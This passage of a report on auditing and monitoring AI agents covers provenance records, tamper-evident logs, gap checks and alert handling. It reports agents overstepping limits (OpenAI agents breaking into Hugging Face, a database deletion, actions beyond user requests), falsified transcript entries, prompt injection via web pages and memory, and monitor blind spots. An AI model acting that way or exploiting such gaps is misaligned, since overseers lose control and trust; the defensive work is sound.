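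The paper illustrates the scheme with a five-step failure. First, an agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction. The page is so long that the harness summarizes the history, and the summary omits a condition the user set. The agent then saves some of the page's content to its memory. In a later session, the harness loads that memory and the agent takes a prohibited action. Finally, the harness restores the workspace to an earlier state, but the server that runs the model keeps its working state from the session.

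A log of tool calls from the later session would show the prohibited action but not the web page, which the agent read in an earlier session. With the full records, the auditor can trace the action back to its inputs. One of them is the memory, and the record of its creation identifies the web page as an untrusted source. The record of the summary shows the missing condition, and the record of the restoration shows that the server's state was never reset.

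That last detail matters because leftover state can affect later decisions. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which it changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text no longer appeared in the request. A company that uses a commercial model often can't inspect the server's state. In that case the harness should record that the state is unknown and, after a restoration, resend the prompt in a way that avoids reusing the old state.

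The five steps are an illustration. Researchers have measured several of these failures separately, but no common benchmark has yet tested the whole chain.

### The test with planted faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. There were 20 runs for each of six types of fault: planted instructions with a false source, conditions lost in a summary, memories that overstated their source's authority, approvals reused after a restoration, leftover server state, and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled untrusted data. The researchers compared their own records with OpenTelemetry-style traces and a log of tool calls alone:

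| Records | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full records, checks by ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

With standard traces, the checker flagged 42 of the 120 harmless runs. The traces had no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate uses of a privilege looked like violations, much as in the study of replayed logs. The tool-call log caused no false alarms but revealed only 20 of the 120 faults. The checks run by ordinary code missed only conditions that were lost when a summary reworded them.

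The links between items and their sources matter most. Without them, success at finding the faulty step fell to 48.3%, as noted earlier. It fell to 65.0% without the details of approvals and server state, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

Shah and Kathrotia built both the faults and the system under test, and the six types of fault correspond closely to the fields in their records. For example, a log that didn't count how many times each approval was used was almost bound to miss a reused approval. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which fields reveal which faults, but it doesn't show how common these faults are or how well the records would work on unanticipated ones. Shah and Kathrotia say that live workloads still need testing.

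A company can introduce the eight records in stages. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals, then adding sources and labels, then summaries and memory, and finally restorations. The support company could check the approval rule after the first stage, but it might need the second to find out how B's address reached the email.

### The cost in time and storage

Writing the records takes very little time. The typical delay was 12.5 to 22.1 millionths of a second at seven of the eight points and 81.6 millionths at the eighth, where the harness shortened the history. Checks that need a model take longer because each adds a model call.

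Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a tool some of them built that checks and records each tool call before the harness executes it. For each call, Aegis stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and whether it allowed or blocked the call. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model's response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis records which component made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

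Storage is also cheap as long as the records contain pointers instead of full text. The average record in Shah and Kathrotia's test took 524 bytes, so a thousand records take about 0.5 MB. The totals for two deployments would be:

| Deployment | Records per day | Storage per day | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs a day, 200 records each | 10,000 | 5.2 MB | 1.9 GB |
| 1 million runs a day, 1,000 records each | 1 billion | 0.52 TB | 191 TB |

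A year of records from the smaller deployment would fit on a cheap memory stick. The larger one needs a proper archive, which a company running a billion agent steps a day can probably afford.

The text itself can take far more space. Suppose a run makes 60 model calls, each with a 400-kilobyte prompt that stays mostly the same from one call to the next. Copying the whole prompt each time would take 24 MB per run, or 24 TB a day for a million daily runs. If the harness stores each piece of text once and refers to it by number, the run may need little more than 0.4 MB.

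Screenshots are the main exception. An agent that operates a desktop or a website may see a screen that nobody can reproduce later, so the harness has to keep the image. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a thousand steps with full screenshots take up between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes. For the larger deployment, that would be at least 100 TB a day. Keeping only the relevant part of each screen, or only the changes since the previous image, takes less space.

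### Personal data and secrets in the logs

A complete record of customer A's task would also contain customer B's address, so the company would hold the leaked data in one more place. Logs can also contain credentials. If the harness records all of a tool call's arguments and one of them is an access token, anyone who can read the log can use the token. If the agent can read the log, it effectively gains the token's permissions. The harness should therefore replace each credential with an identifier before it writes the entry. The identifier is enough to show which credential the agent used.

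Customer numbers are harder to protect, because the auditor needs to compare them. An ordinary hash offers little protection when there are only 400 customers, since anyone could hash every customer number and look for a match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The same customer always produces the same value, so an auditor can tell, without learning who either customer was, that the agent read one customer's record and emailed another. This is enough to check the rule about reads and emails, but finding B's address in the message requires the text.

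The usual solution is to keep the full text in a separate store with stricter access. OpenTelemetry's guidance on recording content recommends this for live systems where the data is sensitive or bulky. Most staff can then use the records to find slow or failing steps, but only an authorised investigator can open the messages.

A company that stores the text separately still has to decide how long to keep it. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to limit the personal data they hold. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with keeping detailed records for audits. They suggest redaction and selective recording, but haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. If the company deletes an email's text and keeps the rest of the record, an auditor can still check who approved the email but not whether it revealed an address.

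An agent's memory complicates deletion further. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping any part of a transcript that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise nobody can trace where the memory came from. A company that wants to delete old transcripts may therefore have to delete the memories based on them as well.

### How many companies have such records

Survey results suggest that many companies lack complete records of what their AI agents do. In Illumio's survey on AI controls, which Zorz reported in October 2026, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey covered 10 markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026).

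Even the 49% may be too high, because respondents were assessing themselves, and few people can know that their records include every action unless they have compared them with an independent source. In the same survey, 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, and a company may have no records for an agent it didn't know about. On the other hand, Illumio sells products that restrict what software can reach, so it benefits if companies believe they have a problem.

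Other surveys ask different questions but give a similar impression. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that Arkose Labs, another security vendor, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February. Only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 24% of respondents said their organisation requires logging when an agent exceeds its scope. Another 38% said theirs requires human approval, which may also leave a record, so probably more than 24% keep one.

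Nian and colleagues looked for evidence in public code instead. Agent Audit, a scanning tool by some of the same researchers, reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of the findings critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

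The 617 findings provide little direct evidence about auditing, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it accurately, or be secure and keep no log. Some of the findings may also be false alarms, since the scanner placed only 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it produced 680 raw findings and classified 615 as likely false positives. A more direct test would run each project on a set of known tasks and measure how completely and accurately its logs record them.

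## Protecting the records from alteration and loss

Even a complete record is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after the incident, because careful edits are hard to spot by reading. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered one entry in each of 115 coding-agent records and showed the altered and original copies separately to AI models and panels of three people. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. The human panels flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The company therefore has to protect the records through how it stores them.

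### Keeping the agent away from its own records

The harness should write the records, because the model may misreport what it did, and should store them where the agent can't change them. Most agents instead keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A false entry can also affect what the agent does next. In *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and all three accepted a forged transcript entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. Falsified entries also appeared in transcripts from the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

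Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends giving the harness a credential that can add entries to the store but can't read, change or delete them. The agent's tools must not be able to reach the store by another route. If the support company kept its log in the same database where the agent adds customer notes, the agent might be able to edit the log too. An auditor can check for this by trying to change an old entry from inside the agent's environment.

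Ideally, the people who run the workflow can't change the records either. A manager who would have to report the leak of customer B's address has a motive to remove the evidence. Shah and Kathrotia leave this threat out of their design, which assumes nobody rewrites the store. They also note that write isolation doesn't stop an attacker from flooding the log with events or steering the agent towards an unlogged action.

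### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of records on four levels. Each still leaves some way to falsify them:

| Level | How it works | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing reveals a change | Edit any entry |
| 1: append-only | The store accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletion or reordering | Switch off the restriction, if they administer the store |
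| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains the hash of the one before | Rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards |
| 3: signed | A secret key produces a signature that outsiders can check with a public key | Sign a false entry, if they hold the secret key |

The scale grades the mechanism, not who controls it. An append-only store run by another company may protect records from a dishonest administrator better than a signed log whose key the administrator holds.

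### A chain of five records

Suppose the harness wrote five records for customer A's email. Each record's hash is computed from that record's content and the previous record's hash. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator sets the task | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent queries the database | 7c1e | 41d9 |
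| 3 | Database returns rows for A and B | 41d9 | b83a |
| 4 | Employee approves the email | b83a | 0f62 |
| 5 | Mail tool sends the email | 0f62 | e5a7 |

Someone then changes record 3 to "Database returns rows for A". A verifier recomputes each record's hash and compares it with the one stored in the next record:

| Link | Recomputed hash | Stored hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
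| 2 to 3 | 41d9 | 41d9 | Match |
| 3 to 4 | 92c4 | b83a | No match |
| 4 to 5 | 0f62 | 0f62 | Match |

The verifier can tell that somebody changed either record 3 or the hash stored in record 4, but not what the original contained or who made the change.

A forger who can write to the whole log can repair the break. Putting 92c4 into record 4 changes record 4's hash, so the forger must also update the value stored in record 5, which changes record 5's hash from e5a7 to, say, 3b90. All four links then match, and only someone who kept a copy of e5a7 can tell that the chain was altered.

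The end of the chain is also vulnerable, because no later record refers to record 5. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, points out that a valid chain remains valid when its last entries are removed. To detect such a removal, a verifier therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

### Proving one record among a million

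A verifier checking one record against the latest hash of a chain has to work through every later record. A Merkle tree makes this check much faster. The harness hashes each record, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

A tree of eight records has four pairs, then two groups of four, then the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the hashes of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

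Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of a million records needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. The auditor also doesn't have to see any other customer's records.

### Depositing the latest hash elsewhere

Suppose the company sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, and the auditor receives e5a7. An administrator who rewrites the chain the next day gets a different hash, 3b90, and can't change the auditor's copy to match. The hash reveals nothing useful about the records' content, so the company can also publish it. Records written since the last deposit can still be altered without detection, which is a reason to deposit hashes often.

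In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several places for the deposit. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that agree in advance on whom to trust can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. A public blockchain requires no such agreement, which could help if the support company and the courier have a dispute. For 100,000 records with a deposit after every 100, they estimate a cost of $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

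### Agent Flight Recorder and Aegis

The Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain deposits. Each record has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, where the context came from, which code versions were in use, and who delegated the task. The records omit the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

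Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder on synthetic logs of 10,000 events, with each kind of tampering at ten positions:

| Tampering | Detected with hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With deposits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second, conflicting version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

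There were no false alarms. Checking the chain alone missed changes to the final record, as in the five-record example. A conflicting version is internally consistent, so only a comparison with the deposited hashes exposed it. These results largely follow from the design, so they are better evidence that the software works as intended than that it would withstand a real attacker. If an attacker takes over the machine, for example, the recorder can't ensure that later entries are true.

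The median time to write a record was about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and each record used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and preparing a deposit.

Aegis, which checks tool calls before they run, records each call, its own decision and any human review. It signs each record with a key specific to the agent and links the records in a hash chain, which puts it on Nian and colleagues' highest level. Its median delay of 8.3 milliseconds is far longer than the Flight Recorder's because it includes a trip to a server and a policy check. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports that 1% of calls in tests took longer than 23.1 milliseconds, and that the checks wrongly flagged 6 legitimate database queries among 500 harmless calls. The evaluation covered blocking, delays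 and false alarms, but not tampering with the records.

Neither system records an action that bypasses it.

### Why a perfect chain can be incomplete

Records have integrity if nobody has changed them since the harness wrote them, and they are complete if the harness recorded every relevant action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

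Zhao and colleagues also prove that signatures can't solve this problem. Two histories could be identical except that, in the second, the agent also sent a forbidden email and the harness left it out of the records. If no independent system recorded that email, the auditor sees the same records in both cases and so can't safely conclude in either that every email complied.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness omit or invent a message in 28 runs. The chain passed verification every time because the record was false before the harness hashed it.

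Records can also go missing without dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, an open-source coding harness that Dai and colleagues ran unmodified, left tool calls that the model had requested out of its records. The harness had rejected the replies that contained them and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that simultaneous writing to one log silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Sending all entries through a single writer, as the Flight Recorder does, avoids these losses.

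### Checking for gaps

A few simple checks reveal different kinds of gap:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number on every action | A missing number between two recorded ones | Losses at the end; actions that never got a number |
| Heartbeat, a short entry at fixed intervals | A period when logging stopped | A single lost entry |
| List of expected stages | An approved email with no record of sending | An action with no records at all |
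| Comparison with the receiving system's log | An email sent but not logged, or logged but not sent | Actions on systems outside the comparison |

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) scores the third check as the share of an action's expected stages that left a record. An email that should have a policy check, an approval, a sending entry and a result scores 75% if one is missing. Blocked and abandoned actions should leave records too, or an auditor may mistake them for gaps in the records.

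Sequence numbers give a reliable estimate of how many actions occurred only for some kinds of loss. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used gaps in the numbers to calculate a range meant to contain the true number of actions 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94% of simulations that lost records one by one, but never when outages removed 12 records in a row, and almost never when one action in 20 bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers.

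Comparing the records with an independent log is stronger, provided each is checked against the other. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of the messages between harness and model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the separate log exactly, so a provider's copies can serve as a further check. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes another option, in which the receiving system issues a receipt for each action. Whoever runs the log that stores the receipts could still withhold some, so the company may want to deposit them in several independent logs.

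When no single system records every action, an auditor can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose the auditor finds evidence of 120 of the agent's actions in the final state of the company's data and its outgoing mail, and the harness's log contains 114 of these, or 95%. If the log also recorded 95% of the actions that left no visible result, and it contains 190 actions in total, the agent took about 190 / 0.95 = 200 actions. The 190 actions in the log and the six found only in the data and mail add up to 196, so about four are in neither source.

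Theodoro tested this method by repeatedly stopping and restarting a system's log-forwarding components. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from every log. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the final state, the range was right in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the remaining logs tended to fail together. The method can also fail without warning. In simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, the range was right only 19% of the time.

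A company can prevent some gaps in its records by blocking each action until its record is safely stored, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) proposes. A logging failure then stops the workflow, so this approach may suit refunds and outgoing emails better than routine reads.

### How long the records last

The support company doesn't control how long its model provider keeps requests and responses. Darinor reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's published default for its programming interface was 30 days, or zero under a zero-retention agreement. With the 30-day default, if customer A complained 25 days after an exchange, the company would have five days to request the provider's copy. These terms differ between products and can change, so the company should check its current contract and note the deadline before an incident.

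Records on the company's side can disappear even sooner. Many agents run in containers, temporary environments that the platform deletes after a task, along with any logs inside. The harness should send records out as it writes them and keep each one until the store confirms receipt. In Theodoro's tests, forwarding software with default settings stopped trying to send some records when an outage outlasted its retries. The store also needs a backup, because a deposited hash can prove that a record existed but can't restore its content.

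When a complaint arrives, the company may need a legal hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant to a dispute or investigation. For customer A's email, the hold should cover the transcript, the original history behind any summary, the memory files and the mail server's log. The company should also ask the courier and the model provider to preserve their records.

Customer B may ask the company to erase the leaked address. Deleting it from a chained record would break the chain, just as tampering does. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each record's content outside the chain, encrypted with its own key. The chain holds only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. Destroying the key makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. But their system can derive that key again from a key for the whole batch, and the batch key from a master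 key, so the company has to destroy those keys too, after re-encrypting whatever it needs to keep.

Whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details can still be linked to customer B. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, and other laws require some records to be kept for a minimum period. The company should therefore record why it is keeping the address, and delete it when that reason no longer applies.

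## Monitoring a running workflow and acting on alerts

Good records would let an auditor work out how customer B's address reached customer A, but only once somebody thinks to look. Monitoring means checking the records as the harness writes them, and alerting a person or stopping the workflow when something looks wrong. A monitor might have reported the leak within minutes, before customer A complained and before the agent made the same mistake with other customers.

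An alert can't undo the action that caused it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so no alert to a person would have prevented it. Actions that are hard to reverse still need a check before the tool call, while monitoring afterwards is suitable for other actions.

### Kinds of monitor

| Kind | Example for the support agent | What it needs from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on one action | A refund exceeds what the customer paid | Tool, arguments, amount paid |
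| Rule over a sequence | An email to one customer follows a read of another's record | Order of steps, customer numbers, any approvals and times |
| Anomaly detection | The agent reads 300 records in an hour instead of the usual 20 | Weeks of earlier activity for comparison |
| Model that reads actions | The agent closes an account when the customer only asked about a bill | User's request, tool calls, sometimes results |
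| Model that reads reasoning | The agent writes that it will guess the customer number | The visible reasoning, if the provider supplies it |

Fixed rules need few resources and behave predictably, but they catch only the failures someone anticipated. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which fixed rules caught a high share of attacks only when the failures fell into a few recurring patterns.

Anomaly detection can reveal a failure that nobody predicted. An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to discover its agents' July 2026 intrusion. But unusual activity is often legitimate, such as a burst of refunds for a faulty product. And if the agent has read too many records since its first day, the monitor will treat that as normal.

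A model can assess cases that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made it worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's request, perhaps because the agent's explanations biased its decisions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

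That design would probably not have caught customer A's email. The monitor could read an address in the message, but without the database's results it couldn't identify the address as customer B's. A sequence rule could catch the email if the harness recorded the customer number on every row.

Anthropic regards action monitors and reasoning monitors as complementary. A harmful action may follow harmless-looking reasoning, and reasoning may reveal a bad intention before any action does.

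### Replaying old runs through a rule checker

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how far general rules over sequences can go. This is the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, and it used MonPoly, a program that checks a log against rules written in temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. One of their rules reads:

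□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*))

At every step (□), if the agent destroys any object *a*, someone must have approved that earlier (⧫). Four similar rules covered switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

On runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The rate was highest in banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs.

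Gaps in the logs explain most of this. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule requiring approval fired on every payment or deletion it detected. In STAC, a second set of recorded attacks, only 6 of 483 runs contained an explicit approval. Neither set had real timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test timed rules, such as one that allows a data export only within 24 hours of consent.

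These gaps are typical of attack benchmarks but may not be typical of company logs. An AgentDojo run contains only one message from the user, who never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. The 29.3% therefore reflects monitoring without approvals, and a company that records approvals should do better.

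More specific rules also reduced false alarms. In two of the banking runs, the agent read the inbox, looked up past transactions and sent money. The harmless payment went to a supplier in the transaction history, while the other went to an account number that appeared only in an email. A rule that checks only the payment can't distinguish the two. When the researchers changed the payment rule to fire only on recipients missing from earlier account data, false alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

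Rules of this kind can't detect problems that depend on the meaning of text. The general rules were barely useful on R-Judge, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs, where they flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe runs involved problems such as misinformation or bad advice, which leave no distinctive pattern of actions.

### Duties left undone

Most monitors look for things an agent shouldn't do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when an agent fails to do something it should. For instance, an agent may be allowed to use a secret key but fail to remove it afterwards, leaving it where others can find it.

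The test contains 240 runs of coding and terminal tasks. Half of the runs leave at least one safety duty undone, for a total of 339 missing duties, and the other half leave no duty undone. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, identified 48.97% of the missing duties. Three models built specifically as safety monitors each found 5.6% or less, probably because their training focused on forbidden actions.

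The 49% is a share of individual duties. Claude Opus 4.8 did better at detecting whether anything was missing, giving a warning in 93% of the incomplete runs, but it also raised a false alarm in 21% of the complete runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised a false alarm in only 4% of the complete runs, but gave no warning in 37% of the incomplete ones.

Recall (the share of missing duties found) was lower when the run continued for longer after the earliest duty arose. Averaged over five models, it was 43% when the run ended within four actions of that point and 25% when more than sixteen actions followed. The answer key is uncertain, since the two engineers who reviewed it initially agreed on the full list of duties for only 82% of the runs.

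Feng and colleagues also trained their own model, which found 57.5% of the missing duties. In a separate test, they gave the model's list to a coding agent that was about to finish. The agent then completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%.

When a company knows a duty in advance, it shouldn't rely on a model to detect that the duty was missed. For example, if every complaint must get a reply within two days, a timer that starts when the complaint arrives is enough. Models are more useful for duties that arise during a task, such as deleting a temporary copy of customer data. The harness can help by recording each of these duties as it arises.

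### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a workflow takes a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. The day's alerts would be:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 834 hours, a full day's work for more than 100 people. Staff would soon stop reading them carefully. This is the base-rate problem. When harm is rare, even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false alerts than real ones.

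Catching more of the harmful actions would barely help, because a monitor that caught all ten would add only one true alert and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

A company can get closer to that by monitoring fewer actions. Suppose only 50,000 of the million actions send data out or change a record, and nine of the ten harmful actions are among them. Monitoring only those 50,000 cuts the false alerts to about 500, but the monitor never checks the tenth harmful action.

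A monitor can also review in stages. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent begins with a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. A slower check, in which the model reasons about the action, then reviews only what the fast check flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the slower check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also increased misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

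In other words, Anthropic's slower check kept about 89% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. A similar check in the example would change the figures as follows:

| Design | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on every action | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Monitor on the 50,000 riskier actions | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Slower check added | 7.2 | 25 | 22% |

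One person could now review the day's alerts in under three hours, but the company misses nearly three harmful actions a day instead of one. Having fewer alerts may still be the better choice, since nobody could have read the original 10,000 properly.

Risk tiers let the company make a different trade-off for riskier actions. If 2,000 of the actions are large refunds or bulk exports, the company could give these a stricter setting that catches nearly everything but wrongly flags 5%. That would add only about 100 false alerts before the slower check, whereas using the same setting for every action would add 50,000.

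Anthropic's coding tool sorts actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files need no check, and neither do edits inside the project, because version control can reverse them. The monitor checks everything else, including web requests and commands. These tiers wouldn't suit the support agent, since reading the wrong customer's record can itself be a breach. Anthropic also warns that the monitor doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

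Staging also limits how much computing monitoring needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight detectors check a model's internal activity on every piece of text it produces and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't inspect this internal activity, so its own fast check has to work from requests and tool calls.

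### From an alert to a decision

A correct alert is useless if nobody acts on it. Before the workflow starts, the company has to settle who owns each kind of alert, how severe it is, how soon the owner must respond, who may stop the work, and what happens if nobody answers. For the support agent, the rules might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Owner | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
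| High | The agent is deleting customer records | On-call engineer, paged at any hour | 15 minutes | The harness suspends the agent's credentials |
| Medium | An email contained another customer's address | Support manager | 1 hour | The harness pages the on-call engineer and holds outgoing emails |
| Low | The agent retried a blocked call | The agent's business owner | Next working day | The alert goes to the weekly review |

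The owner of an alert should be a named person on a rota, because people who share a mailbox can each assume somebody else is dealing with it. Examples make severity easier to grade consistently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

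OpenAI adopted a stricter rule in August 2026 for its most capable models. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

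The important feature here is that work stops by default unless somebody proves that there is no problem. Many on-call arrangements instead let work continue until somebody proves that there is one. The difference matters when an alert is ambiguous. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised after one such alert that the evaluation need not stop, and two weeks later its agents broke into Hugging Face.

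The rule still leaves time for harm. If the system detects something at 02:00 and takes the full half-hour to notify staff, and staff take their full half-hour to act, the pause comes at 03:00. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make 720 more calls by then. The pause could also come later, because the notification time is only a goal and the pause depends on staff following the rule. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it is working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short time. Its eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

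Pausing by default is practical only if severe alerts are usually real. If all 25 false alerts in the example triggered a page and a few took longer than half an hour to resolve, the workflow would stop several times a day, and managers would be tempted to weaken the rule.

Responders also need the authority and the means to stop the work. An engineer who needs a director's approval first may miss the deadline. OpenAI's plan specifies who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt all evaluations of a given type at once, so that responders don't have to find each one.

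Anthropic's coding tool shows how software can handle alerts when no one is available to respond. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the session has no user to ask, the tool ends the process.

Stopping a session at the first block would be too disruptive. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 harmless tool calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent.

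### Auditing the monitoring itself

An auditor can start by comparing the list of agents from the access audit with the list of workloads that each monitor covers. Before July 2026, OpenAI had monitors reading its models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour.

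An auditor should list every setting that disables a monitor, who can use it, and whether its use leaves a record elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged chats, so no reviewer received them. Anthropic later had a model check the affected chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

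The next step is to plant test events, because reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions won't work when harm is rare. In the original example, the monitor misses one harmful action among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so a sample of 1,000 has roughly a 0.1% chance of including it. For a test event, the auditor can have the agent's account email one invented customer's details to another invented customer, using mailboxes the company controls. The people who handle alerts shouldn't know when the tests will happen.

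Each test has to run all the way to the response. Suppose the auditor plants 20 events:

| Stage | Events that got this far |
|---|---|
| Planted | 20 |
| Flagged by the fast check | 18 |
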